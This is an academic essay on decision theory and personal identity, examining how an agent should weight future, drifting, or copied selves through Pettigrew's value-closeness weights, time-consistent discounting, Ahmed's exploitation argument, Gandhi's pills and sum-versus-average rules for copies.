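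Parfit's story of a Russian nobleman suggests that shared values matter too. In Pettigrew's retelling, Pyotr is a young socialist who will inherit large estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants who farm it. Only his wife Anna can cancel the document, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks. By the time he inherits, he has lost his ideals and asks her to cancel it. Parfit thinks Anna should refuse. Someone who receives a promise can normally release the other person from it, so if the older Pyotr can't release Anna, he must in some important sense not be the man she made the promise to.

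Pettigrew therefore suggests giving more weight to selves whose utilities are closer to the present self's. Closeness here depends only on how far the two selves disagree about outcomes that the decision might bring about. A future self may have strong and unusual opinions about whether George Eliot should be prime minister, but these are irrelevant to how much that self should count when Fernando chooses a pension.

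### The Stoic Objection

The Stoics advised people to bring their desires into line with the world. Pettigrew's "Stoic Objection" is that weighting selves equally would often require this.

His simplest case has one past, one present and one future self, and the person can't change the world. If she keeps her values, all three selves score the world at m. If she adapts to her surroundings, her future self will score it at a higher number, n. With equal weights, the average score is m if she keeps her values and (2m + n)/3 if she adapts, which is always higher. Since people do absorb the values of those around them, equal weights imply that someone in a misogynistic society who couldn't change it should try to become a misogynist.

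In his second case, she could improve the world instead. If she becomes an activist, her society will become less oppressive and all three selves will score the result at n. If she learns to accept the oppression, her past and present selves will score the result at m, which is lower than n, but her future self will score it at k, which is higher than n. Adapting is better when

(2m + k)/3 > n

or, rearranging, when k is greater than 3n − 2m. For example, if m is 2 and n is 6, she should learn to like the oppression whenever that would bring her future self's score above 14.

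We could avoid this by giving no weight to any self with impermissible values, such as approval of oppression. Pettigrew has some sympathy with this proposal, but it wouldn't cover milder cases. Suppose an artist trains himself to love advertising because it is easier to succeed in. His new values aren't impermissible, but his friends may still think he has sold out and wonder whether he ever really cared about art.

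Pettigrew's reply is to weight selves by how close their values are. The future self who approves of oppression has very different values from the activist, so it gets a low weight. If we call that weight w, adapting is better only when

w > (n − m)/(k − m)

In the second version of Aneri's choice, m is 2, n is 6 and k is 18, so the threshold is 1/4. Equal weights would give her future self 1/3, so she should adapt. But if her future self's different values reduce its weight to 1/5, she should become an activist.

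The reply works less well in the simplest case. The past and present selves score both options at m, so the future self breaks the tie even if its weight is low, as long as it is positive. To keep her values, the person would need either to give that self no weight or to dislike the change itself, as Yu thinks Faith would dislike losing her ambition.

Even in the second case, the threshold falls as k rises. If the future self would score the oppressive society at 402, a weight just over 1/100 would make adapting the better choice.

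### Does connectedness block the pill?

The pebble pill has the same structure as the activist's choice. Let c measure the connectedness between the agent and the pebble-carrier, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. If the present self's weight is proportional to 1 and the later self's to c, and we divide by the total so that the weights sum to 1, a pill that the later self would score at M has a combined score of

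(5 + cM)/(1 + c)

The unchanged life still scores 60. If c is 0.2, the results are:

| Later self's score after the pill | Combined score if c = 0.2 | Value of c above which the agent takes the pill |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 21 | none |
| 1,000 | about 171 | about 0.06 |
| 10,000 | about 1,671 | about 0.006 |

The agent refuses the ordinary pill however connected the two selves are, since even equal weights give the pill a score of only 52.5. But at c = 0.2 it takes the stronger pill. Counting past selves makes the agent only a little more resistant. If it owes them half as much weight as its present self, and they would also score the pebble-carrier's life at 5, the value of c above which it takes the stronger pill rises from about 0.06 to about 0.09.

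A low weight based on connectedness, like any other fixed weight, protects the agent only if there is a limit to how much utility a pill can produce. Without a limit, the weight has to be zero or shrink towards zero as pills get stronger.

#### A weight of zero

Bricker's comparison with death suggests a weight of zero for the pebble-carrier. This would block every pill, but it would also leave the agent with no reason to care what happened to that self. Williams argued in 1970 that people would still care. Someone who learns that she will be tortured tomorrow is afraid, and hearing that she will first lose her memories and character won't comfort her much.

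A cut-off at zero could also be a problem for Steven, who has to choose between two cures for his depression. If both cured selves have the same positive weight, however small, he should take Drug C, which would make him like the cold climate he lives in. Weighting by connectedness therefore gives the right answer, unlike Hibbard's rule. But if being cured would change Steven so much that both selves got no weight, he would have no reason to prefer one drug to the other.

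#### A weight that shrinks

Pettigrew prefers a weight that shrinks as a future self's values move away from the present self's. He notes that if Fernando's weights depended only on shared memories and beliefs, a future self who wanted the money badly enough would always get its way, which seems wrong. If the weights also depend on shared values, a more extreme future self gets less weight. Pettigrew says that the stronger desire and the lower weight balance out, so Fernando should still commit part of his pension to charity.

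Whether they do balance depends on how fast the weight falls. Let d be the gap between the two selves' scores for life after a pill, which is 95 for the ordinary pill and 995 for the stronger one. If the later self's weight is w, the combined score is 5 + wd, so the agent refuses the pill only if wd is less than 55. If w is 10/d, every pill has a combined score of 15, and the agent refuses them all. If w is 1/√d, the combined score is about 15 for the ordinary pill and about 37 for the stronger one, so the agent refuses both. But a pill that the later self would score at 10,000 has a combined score of about 105, and the agent takes it. To block every pill, the weight must fall at least as fast as the gap grows. Pettigrew's general proposal, that closer selves should get more weight, doesn't guarantee this.

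A weight that falls this fast also has a drawback. Suppose someone is deciding whether to have a child and doesn't much want one now. If w is 10 divided by d, it makes no difference whether she would come to love being a parent moderately or more than anything she has ever known. If the weight falls even faster, she has less reason to become a parent the more she would love it. Pettigrew rejected rankings because they ignore how strongly selves prefer one thing to another, but under this rule the strength of a later preference makes no difference or even counts against it. The rule can't distinguish a parent's love from a strong desire for a pebble, because the weight depends only on how far the later self's scores are from the present self's.

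### How people weight their future selves

Psychologists have found some evidence that people care less about future selves who seem less connected to them. In *Psychological connectedness and intertemporal choice* (2010), Daniel Bartels and Lance Rips describe five studies. In two of them, participants rated the psychological connection between two parts of their lives. The stronger the connection, the less they discounted money, or good days at work, over the period in between. This correlation doesn't establish that connection causes patience, since patient people may feel closer to their future selves. The other three studies used fictional characters who go through life-changing events at different ages, which makes it possible to separate the effect of a change in the person from the effect of a longer wait.

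In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Bartels and Urminsky (2011) measured or manipulated how connected people felt to their future selves. Consumers who felt less connected were more willing to accept a smaller reward sooner and less willing to wait in order to save money. According to 임 and 전's Korean review, *미래 자기 연속성과 시점 간 선택*, Hal Ersner-Hershfield and colleagues found in 2009 that people who saw their future selves as more similar to their present ones were more likely to give up a small reward now for a larger one later.

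A later finding has held up less well. In *To Know and to Care*, Bartels and Urminsky (2015) reported that feeling connected to the future reduces spending mainly when people think about what else they could do with the money. When Chandler and Kline Struhl repeated this work in 2026, reminding people of those alternatives made them less willing to buy, but the effect did not depend on how connected they felt to their future selves. The failed replication doesn't directly undermine the 2011 results, which concern patience rather than the effect of such reminders.

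It is also unclear what people are judging when they say how connected they feel to their future selves. Urminsky and Bartels note that the number of features two selves share does not always best predict whether people think someone has remained the same person. A rule based on a simple measure of similarity might therefore not match how people ordinarily care about their future.

Another group of psychologists modelled the choice between possible selves. In their models, the value of becoming a different self is a weighted average of how that self would rate its experiences and how the present self rates them. They tested the models in four online experiments with hypothetical choices.

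In the first two experiments, participants could choose between petting a puppy for five minutes and receiving a mild electric shock for five minutes. They rated the puppy at about 70 and the shock at about −65 on a scale from −100 to 100. The first experiment offered them a button that would temporarily make the puppy 20 points more pleasant, and 71 per cent said they would press it. In the second, the button would make the shock more pleasant than the puppy, and only 31 of 64 said they would press it. The psychologists estimate that people gave their present tastes a weight of about 0.1. This fits the average ratings, because someone who expected to rate the shock at 90 after pressing the button would be indifferent to pressing it if that weight was about 0.13.

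If the agent gave its present values a weight of 0.1, it would score the ordinary pebble pill at 90.5 and take it. But people may care much less about keeping their taste in puppies for five minutes than about keeping their friends and ambitions for life, and a single weight can't reflect that difference. It also leaves out an attitude that Yu's defence of desire theories relies on. Many participants in the first experiment turned down extra pleasure from something they already liked, and one objected that it was "like taking a drug".

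The third experiment concerned beliefs. Only 24 of 64 participants would press a button that would make them certain, without evidence, that the puppy was behind the left-hand door. Pettigrew's formula likewise treats beliefs differently from values.

In the last experiment, 107 participants imagined a device that could make them happier but less intelligent, or more intelligent but less happy. About half chose to stay as they were, 28 per cent chose more happiness and 21.5 per cent chose more intelligence. Those who chose happiness thought losing intelligence would change them less than those who chose intelligence thought it would. The psychologists suggest adding a separate penalty for becoming a different self, however much that self would enjoy its life. Like the desires Yu attributes to Faith, a fixed penalty would only raise the score a pill has to reach.

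None of these experiments can show which weights are right. People who care less about a distant self may be responding sensibly to a real difference, as Parfit would allow, or making the mistake Socrates described.

### Could every sentient being be a future self?

Weighting future selves by connectedness gives little weight to one who has changed a lot, and even less to a stranger. A recent speculative essay, *An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity*, proposes instead that a purely self-interested agent should care to some extent about the experiences of all sentient beings, because it can't be sure that those experiences won't be its own. The essay calls this "Eternalized Expected Utility".

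The argument starts from two views of identity. According to closed individualism, each person is a separate subject, and only some experiences will ever be hers. According to open individualism, there is in some sense a single subject who has everyone's experiences. The essay argues that nobody can tell from the inside which view is true, because experience would seem the same either way. Philosophical argument hasn't settled the question either, so a rational agent should give both views a significant probability. It should then treat other people's pain as pain it might itself undergo, and take account of it like any other uncertain risk.

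The essay concludes that extreme exploitation is irrational, because it benefits one life at the expense of many others that may also be the agent's own. It doesn't conclude that everyone should become completely altruistic, since people still need to look after themselves.

The argument does not easily support this moderate conclusion. Suppose an agent gives open individualism a probability of one in a thousand. If it adds up the utility of everyone it might be, the interests of eight billion other people get eight million times as much weight as its own. If it takes an average, as Bricker does over the moments of a life, open individualism makes up only a thousandth of the calculation and the agent can remain almost entirely selfish. The essay presents its formula as a sum, which would make the agent far more altruistic than the conclusion suggests.

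The approach would also remove any protection that connectedness gives against the pebble pill. If a complete stranger's experiences might be the agent's own, the pebble-carrier's might be too, however different its values are.

Parfit's work, which the essay claims to extend, gives a reason to resist the argument even if open individualism is true. If identity isn't what matters in survival, it would matter little whether a stranger who has none of the agent's memories and carries out none of its intentions was in some deep sense the same subject.

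The weakest premise is that an agent who can't rule out open individualism must give it more than a negligible probability. We can't rule out from experience that the world began five minutes ago, complete with false memories, but we don't plan our lives around the possibility. The essay also argues that nobody can be certain her experience will ever end, because she could never observe that it had ended. But people are confident that they sleep without dreaming, even though they can't observe dreamless sleep while it is happening. To give open individualism a significant probability, an agent would need positive reasons to think it is true, and being unable to refute it from experience is not one.

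## What happens when each later self sets the weights anew?

An agent that weights its future selves by their connection to its present self must set the weights again tomorrow, when a different self will be the present one. Each self therefore has its own weights, and a plan that one self thinks best may look wrong to the next, even if the agent has learned nothing new.

### Discount functions

In the simplest case, the agent's tastes never change and only its weights do. Pettigrew imagines someone who enjoys every block of chocolate equally and has to eat it on the day she gets it. Her discount function, Dₜ(t′), is the weight that her self at time t gives to a block at a later time t′. If on Monday she doesn't mind whether she gets one block that day or two on Tuesday, her Monday self gives Tuesday a weight of 0.5.

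Three conditions on these weights matter here:

- Delay consistency: at any one time, a delay of a given length reduces a good's value by the same factor whenever the delay begins. If one block next Monday is worth two next Tuesday, then one block next Friday is worth two next Saturday.
- Time consistency: the exchange rate between two dates stays the same as they get closer. If on Monday one block on Thursday is worth two on Friday, the same is true on Tuesday.
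- Stationarity: the discount function looks the same from every date. If on Monday one block that day is worth two the next day, then on Tuesday one block that day is worth two on Wednesday.

Exponential discounting multiplies a good's value by a constant β for each day of delay, so that Dₜ(t′) = β^(t′ − t). The exchange rate between two dates a days apart is then always β^a, whichever dates they are and whenever the agent compares them. Exponential discounting therefore meets all three conditions. Pettigrew proves that no other discount function meets both stationarity and time consistency, a result that goes back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955.

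An agent's preferences can reverse if it counts today's utility in full and halves all later utility, however long the delay. Offered 10 now or 15 tomorrow, it takes the 10, because it values the 15 at only 7.5. A day earlier, it preferred the 15, because both rewards were still in the future and it valued them at 5 and 7.5. An agent that halved utility for each day of delay would also take the 10 now, but it would have preferred the 10 a day earlier too, when it valued the rewards at 5 and 3.75.

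The agent that reverses is stationary, since it applies the same rule every morning. But it lacks delay consistency, because waiting from today until tomorrow halves a reward's value to the agent, while waiting from tomorrow until the day after does not reduce it further.

Many people give answers like this agent's. They would take $100 now over $120 in a week, but $120 in a year and a week over $100 in a year. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, points out that these answers don't yet amount to a reversal, because people give both at the same time. They would have to change their minds when the year was up. He cites a study in rural Nigeria that asked the same people at two different times. It found that 43.4 per cent of them were time-inconsistent, but only about half of those also lacked delay consistency. (Callender, like many economists, uses "stationarity"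 for what Pettigrew calls delay consistency.)

### Ahmed's argument

In *Rationality and Future Discounting*, Ahmed (2018) argues that weights based on connectedness lead to such reversals, because some psychological connections fade faster than others. He compares a person to a lump of metal made of polonium-212, which decays very quickly, and uranium-235, which decays very slowly. The lump loses many atoms early on, but the losses slow down once mostly uranium remains.

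Suppose that Alice's connection to her later selves depends half on memories and half on character traits, and that each day she loses 50 per cent of the remaining memories and 20 per cent of the remaining traits. These rates are unrealistically fast, but they make the pattern easy to see. Her connection to tomorrow's self is 0.65, to the next day's self 0.445 and to the self after that about 0.32. Delaying a good from tomorrow to the next day therefore multiplies its value by about 0.68, while delaying it by one more day multiplies its value by about 0.72. She lacks delay consistency, and if all her days are alike, she is also stationary.

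Ahmed shows how someone could exploit her, using a more extreme version of the same pattern. On Monday, Alice thinks a unit of well-being on Thursday is worth 0.8 units on Wednesday. By Tuesday, she thinks it is worth only 0.2 units. She begins with 60 units due on each day and receives two offers:

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
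| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

On Monday, she gives up 20 units on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday, which she values at 24. On Tuesday, she gives up 40 units on Thursday, which she now values at only 8, for 10 more on Wednesday. She chose both trades freely, but together they leave her 10 units worse off on each day.

Ahmed notes that it wouldn't help Alice to see both offers coming. If she refused Monday's trade, she would still accept Tuesday's and end up with 70 units on Wednesday and 20 on Thursday. By Monday's weights, that is worth 70 + (0.8 × 20) = 86, while accepting both trades is worth 50 + (0.8 × 50) = 90. So on Monday she does best to accept the first trade, even though she thinks the result of both trades is worse than where she began.

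It also doesn't help to add a fixed weight for psychological continuity, which is all-or-nothing. Continuity works like a connection that never fades, so including it only adds one more decay rate, zero, to the mixture.

Alice could avoid exploitation if she weren't stationary. For example, she could always weight the day that comes s days after some fixed starting date in proportion to 1/(1 + s). On the starting date, moving a good from tomorrow to the day after would reduce its value to her by a third, but moving it from eight days away to nine would reduce it by only a tenth. She would grow more patient as time passed, just fast enough never to reverse a preference. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove more generally that an agent is time-consistent if and only if every later self's weights for the remaining dates are proportional to the first self's weights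 for those dates. Ahmed objects that such a rule makes Alice's concern for next week depend on how long she has already lived, which seems irrelevant.

Pettigrew replies that there can be good reasons for weights not to be stationary. If Alice's child is born on 1 September, she will remember the day vividly, so her connection to the next day's self will be stronger than on an ordinary day in March. But this doesn't make her weights change in exactly the way needed to prevent reversals. He also accepts that some people's days are all much alike. Their weights will be stationary but not delay-consistent, and someone could exploit these people.

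### Is an exploitable agent irrational?

Pettigrew therefore rejects the last step of the argument, which infers that an agent is irrational because it is exploitable. Suppose a friend has spare tickets for two musicals, *Hamilton* and *In the Heights*. In the morning, you prefer *Hamilton* and pay a little to have that ticket instead of getting the other for free. By the afternoon, you prefer *In the Heights* and pay a little more to switch, so you end up with a ticket you could have had for free.

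Anyone whose preferences change can lose money like this, whatever the reason for the change. Early in her police training, for example, Aneri gives most weight to her present self and prefers a future with some independence at work. Once she has absorbed the values of the police, she will prefer one with less independence. If being exploitable made people irrational, it would be irrational for her to keep favouring her present self as her values changed.

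Pettigrew replies that you may have no reason to expect anybody to offer you such a pair of trades. He adds that although other preferences would do better against this friend, none would do better in every situation. If you had preferred *In the Heights* all day, you would have saved your money. But if the friend had offered a single choice in the morning, you would have picked the musical that was worse by your actual morning preferences.

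He contrasts this with a similar argument about beliefs. Someone whose degrees of confidence break the laws of probability will accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. A further reason to think this person irrational is that some other set of beliefs would lead to better choices on average across all the bets they might face. Working out that average requires a single utility function to score the results, and there is no such neutral standard when a person's preferences change.

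Callender agrees that the link between exploitation and irrationality is weak, since an exploiter would have to know that a person was going to change her mind and at what prices. He also thinks that time consistency asks too much of people whose tastes and values change. Someone who bought a bright orange car because he had wanted one ten years earlier would seem odd rather than rational. The best case Callender can make for exponential discounting rests on the premises that dates don't matter in themselves and that we should avoid being exploitable. He doesn't find this case compelling, although in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023) he again tries to derive the exponential form from two normative premises.

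These replies show that reversals needn't be irrational, but they can leave an agent worse off even if nobody sets out to exploit it. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares equally about this step and the next but not at all about anything later. It can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 2/3 at the second step to 3/4 at the third and on towards 1. At every step it prefers to wait one more step for the larger reward, so it never collects anything, although each of its selves would have done better by stopping. An exponential discounter would wait for a while and then take the reward.

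Lattimore and Hutter also prove that an agent whose weights are nearly time-consistent can't lose much by its first self's standards. But their limit on the loss includes the sum of the differences between each self's weights and the next's, so many small differences may still allow a large loss.

### Caring about what later selves care about

Time consistency is about whether later selves will carry out the agent's plans. We can also ask whether the agent respects those selves' concerns. Tomorrow's self will care about later days as well as its own. If the agent wants that self to do well by its own standards, it should also count that self's concern for later days.

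Sáez-Martí and Weibull (2002), in *Discounting and Future Selves*, work out which discount functions an agent of this kind could have. They distinguish the utility of a single period from a self's total utility, which also includes its concern for the future. Let f(n) be the weight that the agent's choices give to the utility of the period n steps ahead, with f(0) = 1. Let g(n) be the weight it gives to the total utility of the self at that time. The two are related by

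f(n) = g(1)f(n − 1) + g(2)f(n − 2) + … + g(n)f(0)

The agent can care about utility two periods ahead, for example, both directly, by caring about the self who will have it, and indirectly, by caring about tomorrow's self, who will also care about that utility. So f(2) = g(2) + g(1)f(1), and since g(1) = f(1), we get g(2) = f(2) − f(1)².

Every set of weights f corresponds to exactly one set of weights g, but some of the weights in g may be negative. Sáez-Martí and Weibull call a negative weight "spite", because the agent would then want a later self to have less total utility. They prove that no weight in g is negative if the weights in f are all positive and the ratio of each weight to the one before it never falls.

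An exponential discounter cares directly only about the next self, with a weight of β, and cares about later selves through that self's concern for its own successor. The agent that halves everything after today has weights in g of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so it cares directly about the total utility of every later self. Yet this is the agent that switched from 15 tomorrow to 10 now, so respecting later selves' concerns doesn't guarantee time consistency.

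The agent that never collects its reward also fails this test. Its weights in f are 1 for the next step and 0 for the one after, so g(2) = 0 − 1² = −1. It cares about the next self, who will care about the self after that, so to be indifferent to what happens two steps ahead, it has to cancel that concern with equal spite toward that later self.

Sáez-Martí and Weibull assume that every self uses the same weights and the same utility function. Millner (2016) examines similar models of successive generations and finds that the standard derivations of exponential and related discounting fail when the decision-makers differ, as the selves of an agent whose values change will.

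### Gandhi and the pills

In *Fences on a slippery (snowy) slope*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2012) tells a story about Gandhi to show how values can change by small steps. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. But suppose the pill would make him only 1 per cent less reluctant to kill. He would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity, so he accepts. He then receives the same offer again and again.

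Gandhi might think he can safely take five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth has 95 per cent of his original reluctance, and he minds a little less about becoming more violent. If every Gandhi is willing to become five points less reluctant than he is now, but no more, the pills will eventually turn him into a murderer. Yet it also seems odd for Gandhi to turn down a million for the first pill, since one pill would hardly change him.

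Alexander's remedy is a "Schelling fence". A Schelling point is an arbitrary point that people treat as a dividing line because it stands out. Gandhi could set a fence by swearing to take only five pills. If he didn't trust himself, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if Gandhi took a sixth. The 95 per cent Gandhi would prefer the fence to be at 90 per cent, but it would be too late to move it.

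Time passing can have the same effect as the pills. Alexander describes playing a computer game on a work night. At midnight, ten more minutes seem worth the lost sleep, and at ten past they still do, so he plays until dawn. He recommends deciding in advance to stop at midnight, because that time stands out. At midnight, he can then see the choice as between stopping now and playing all night.

Foresight would help Gandhi more than it helped Alice. Suppose there are 100 pills and that every Gandhi wants as much money as possible, won't accept ending up more than five points below where he is now, and predicts his later selves perfectly. A Gandhi with 5 per cent of his reluctance left will take all the remaining pills. The one with 6 per cent refuses, because he knows that taking one pill would lead him to fall all six points to 0. Anyone between 7 and 11 per cent can safely take pills, because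 he knows he will stop at 6. The one with 12 per cent would also end up at 6, which is too far, so he refuses. The refusals recur every six points up to 96 per cent, so the original Gandhi takes four pills and stops without any fence. With an oath to stop at 95 per cent, he could take a fifth pill and earn another million.

This reasoning starts from the last pill, so it wouldn't work if the offers might go on forever. It would also fail if one Gandhi misjudged what a later one would do.

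### Twenty small steps

A simple model shows how the choice of weights affects this kind of drift. Suppose an agent scores its life at 60 and can change its values in up to twenty small steps. Each new self scores its life 10 per cent higher than the previous self scored its own. Neighbouring selves are very similar, so each gives the next one a weight of 0.95.

Each self compares its own score with a later self's score multiplied by that later self's weight. Since 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, every self thinks the next step is an improvement. To keep the model simple, the weights don't sum to 1, and no self uses its own values to score a later life.

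The weight of 0.95 between neighbouring selves doesn't determine how much the first self should care about its twentieth successor. The weights might compound, giving the nth successor a weight of 0.95ⁿ, or fall in a straight line, giving it a weight of 1 − 0.05n.

| Successor | Its own score | Value to the first self, compounding weights | Value to the first self, straight-line weights |
|---|---|---|---|
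| None (no change) | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1st | 66 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| 5th | 96.6 | 74.8 | 72.5 |
| 10th | 155.6 | 93.2 | 77.8 |
| 15th | 250.6 | 116.1 | 62.7 |
| 16th | 275.7 | 121.3 | 55.1 |
| 20th | 403.7 | 144.7 | 0 |

Compounding weights are exponential, so the agent is time-consistent. The first self approves of the twentieth successor and of every step on the way, and it would make the whole change at once if it could. If each step raised the score by less than about 5.3 per cent, the first self would refuse the first step and every longer series of steps. A series of small steps therefore can't produce a change that this agent would have refused to make all at once.

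That protects the agent's plans but not its values. The twentieth successor could be the pebble-carrier, whose life is worth only 5 by the first self's values. If the pebble-carrier scored its own life at 403.7, the agent would still choose to become it.

With straight-line weights, the first self would most like to stop at the ninth or tenth successor, which it values equally. It would rather not change at all than go as far as the sixteenth, and it gives the twentieth no weight. But the tenth successor restarts the weights from itself. It scores its own life at 155.6 and the twentieth successor at half of 403.7, or about 202, so it keeps changing. Because every self approves the next step, the agent eventually becomes a self to which the first gives no weight.

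Straight-line weights also narrowly fail Sáez-Martí and Weibull's test. The weight on the total utility of the second successor is g(2) = 0.90 − 0.95² = −0.0025. The first self is slightly spiteful towards that successor because the next self will care about it a little more than the first self would like. The disagreement between neighbouring selves is too small to notice, but over twenty steps it grows into complete disagreement.

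### Commitment

Compounding weights keep the agent's selves in agreement but allow the drift. Straight-line weights give the first self a reason to object to the drift, but objecting has no effect unless that self can bind its successors.

In the straight-line version, an agent with perfect foresight would stop drifting, but where it stopped would depend on how many steps were available. With twenty steps, it would stop at the fourth successor, because that self would foresee that one more step would lead to the twentieth. With sixteen, the first self would refuse to begin, though by its own standards it would do better to fix the end point in advance at the ninth or tenth successor. If its values were going to drift anyway, it couldn't refuse to begin, and fixing an end point in advance would be its only protection.

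Lattimore and Hutter suggest that an agent that expects to become short-sighted may benefit from giving something up to commit itself to a plan. If Alice could prevent herself from making Tuesday's trade, she would keep 40 units on Wednesday and 90 on Thursday. Under Monday's weights, that is worth 112, compared with 90 if she makes the trade. On Monday, she should therefore be willing to give up as many as 22 of Wednesday's units to bind herself.

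An agent that can't bind itself can still plan around its later selves. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, a 2023 paper, treats successive selves as players in a game. It gives the example of a young person who has watched older people and expects to discount the future differently in middle age. That person can take the choices they will make in middle age as given and pick the best response to them.

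Commitment also disadvantages the selves it binds. If the first self fixes the limit at the tenth successor, that successor must stay at 155.6 when it could have become a self that it values at about 202. It may reasonably ask why the first self's weights should prevail when its own are no less accurate. Viganò's objection applies here, since the first self has this power only because it came first.

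The objection is strongest when the later self has learned something. A limit on the number of steps would block improvements in the agent's values as firmly as corruptions of them. The agent could let someone else judge whether a change is an improvement or a corruption, instead of permanently banning some changes. For example, the young Pyotr could have asked his wife to cancel the gift of his land only if he later gave her a reason that his younger self would have accepted, instead of making her promise never to cancel it.

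## How should an agent count several future selves that exist at the same time?

The drifting selves in the last example lived one after another. After a fission like that of Parfit's brain-transplant patient, two or more selves are alive at once. Copying could produce many more, since a computer that could run one emulation of someone's brain could probably run a hundred. Each emulation would begin with the original's memories, character and values, so connectedness would give the original no reason to favour one over another. It also wouldn't determine how much the whole group should count.

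Parfit thought dividing in two was about as good as ordinary survival. He saw a reason to think it better, since the two lives together would last twice as long, but Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that he never explained why the extra years should matter so little. If each life is worth 60, the pair might be worth 60, 120 or something in between.

### One life worth 60 or a hundred worth 2

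Suppose an agent can either continue as one self with a life worth 60 or split into a hundred selves with lives worth 2 each. It scores all these lives by its present values, and splitting changes nobody's desires. It could use any of four rules:

- Sum: add up the scores of all the selves.
- Average: add up the scores and divide by the number of selves.
- Divided weight: share out one unit of weight among the selves when they split, then add up their weighted scores.
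- Discount for similarity: add up the scores, but count a self for less if it closely resembles another.

| Rule | One life worth 60 | A hundred different lives worth 2 | A hundred identical lives worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 200 | 200 |
| Average | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Divided weight, equal shares | 60 | 2 | 2 |
| Discount for similarity | 60 | 200 | 2 |

The last row uses the strictest discount, which counts identical lives as one.

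An agent that adds up the values of its future lives prefers the hundred lives, and 31 of them would be enough. If each life were worth only 0.01, it would need 6,001. It would give up a life full of things it cares about for lives that contain almost none of them, as long as there were enough. The agent would end up pursuing a bare quantity of utility because of the number of lives, without any change in its desires. Judging by present values was enough to rule out the pebble pill, but it doesn't rule out this trade. The result resembles Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller, very happy one.

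Enough copies can also offset a low weight on each one. An agent that gives its present self a weight of 0.95 and its later self 0.05 scores the ordinary pebble pill at 4.75 + 5 = 9.75, so it refuses. If the pill also turned the pebble-carrier into twelve copies, each with a weight of 0.05, the score would be 4.75 + 60 = 64.75, and the agent would take the pill. To limit the influence of later selves, the weights must sum to one across simultaneous selves as well as across times.

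There is still a case for using the sum. Suppose an agent with a life worth 60 could create a copy with a life worth 50, leaving its own life unchanged. The copy would be glad to exist, and nobody would be worse off. The sum would rise to 110, but the average would fall to 55, so an agent that averages, or that divides its weight equally between the two selves, would refuse.

### Removing the worse-off copies

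More seriously, averaging can favour killing a self whose life would have been worth living. If an agent splits into two selves with lives worth 60 and 20, the average is 40. If someone then painlessly killed the worse-off self before its life had accumulated any value, the average would rise to 60, so averaging implies that the agent should approve. Averaging can also favour creating misery. If one self has a life worth −60, adding another with a life worth −40 raises the average to −50.

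Fixing the weights when the selves split avoids the first problem. Each self gets a weight of a half, which doesn't change if the other dies. Killing the worse-off self then lowers the score from 40 to 30, because its half now contributes 0. An average would instead give the dead self's weight to the survivor.

A divided weight also stops an agent from gaining by copying its luckiest self. If an agent has one future self at 60 and another at 20, the average is 40. Replacing the self at 60 with ten selves at 60 raises the average to about 56 if every self counts equally. If the ten share the original's half of the weight, the average stays at 40.

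The drawback is that the weights depend on the history of splitting. An agent that splits three ways gives each self a third. If it splits in two and one of those selves then splits again, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The three selves might be just as closely connected to the original in both cases, so it is hard to see why splitting in stages should change the weights so much.

### A lottery with a trillion winners

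*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, a 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, tests averaging on a puzzle from Yudkowsky's *The Anthropic Trilemma*. An agent buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If the ticket wins, a machine will make a trillion copies of the agent, let them all experience winning, and then merge them back into one. The puzzle is whether the agent should expect to experience winning.

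The post replaces this question with one about trades in chocolate bars. Its author feels that a hundred selves having the same experience are no better than one, so before the draw the agent averages over its copies. It won't trade one bar now for two bars for every winning copy, because it values those future bars at only two millionths of a bar.

After the draw and any copying, each self cares about its own chocolate. It doesn't yet know whether it has won, so it considers every self it might be and weights each one by the probability of the outcome in which that self exists. On this basis it has almost certainly won. It will therefore give up one bar in return for two if it has won, for an expected net gain of almost one bar. The original would have given something up to prevent its copies from making this trade.

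The author concludes that such an agent is open to exploitation like Alice's (a "money pump"), and admits in the discussion that "my utility is sub-par, and doesn't work". One reader is more worried that an averaging agent would buy lottery tickets and arrange to die wherever it lost. The author replies that this depends on the value of a world with no copies, and that crazy answers can be patched, whereas an exploitable agent might keep losing utility. The reader thinks people soon notice when they are losing money, but may not recover from a crazy policy. The reader seems right that crazy policies are the worse fault, particularly if Pettigrew is right that being exploitable needn't make an agent irrational.

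Averaging alone doesn't produce the money pump. The original averages over its copies, but each copy then cares only about itself. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, shows how an agent could avoid this change of attitude. In one version of his main example, a fair coin determines whether one self exists (heads) or two identical selves (tails). Every self, without knowing the result, can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If the price is x, the expected gains are:

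- Sum: ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2, so each self should pay up to about 67p.
- Average: ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so each self should pay up to 50p.

Either rule is consistent if the selves stick to the price an original would have chosen for them. But the average depends on whom it includes. If the agent also counts one bystander who gets no coupon, its highest price rises to about 57p, and with many bystanders it approaches 67p.

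Armstrong finds that even selfishness is ambiguous here. A self that cares only about what happens to its own body will pay up to 67p. If it also cares about whichever version of itself exists when there is only one, it will pay no more than 50p.

### An argument for summing

*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma II* replaces the author's intuitions with four assumptions. The agent doesn't value any particular number of copies for its own sake. The original would never pay to change a copy's decisions, and no copy would ever pay to change the original's. No copy has a special status, and every copy decides as the original would in purely personal matters.

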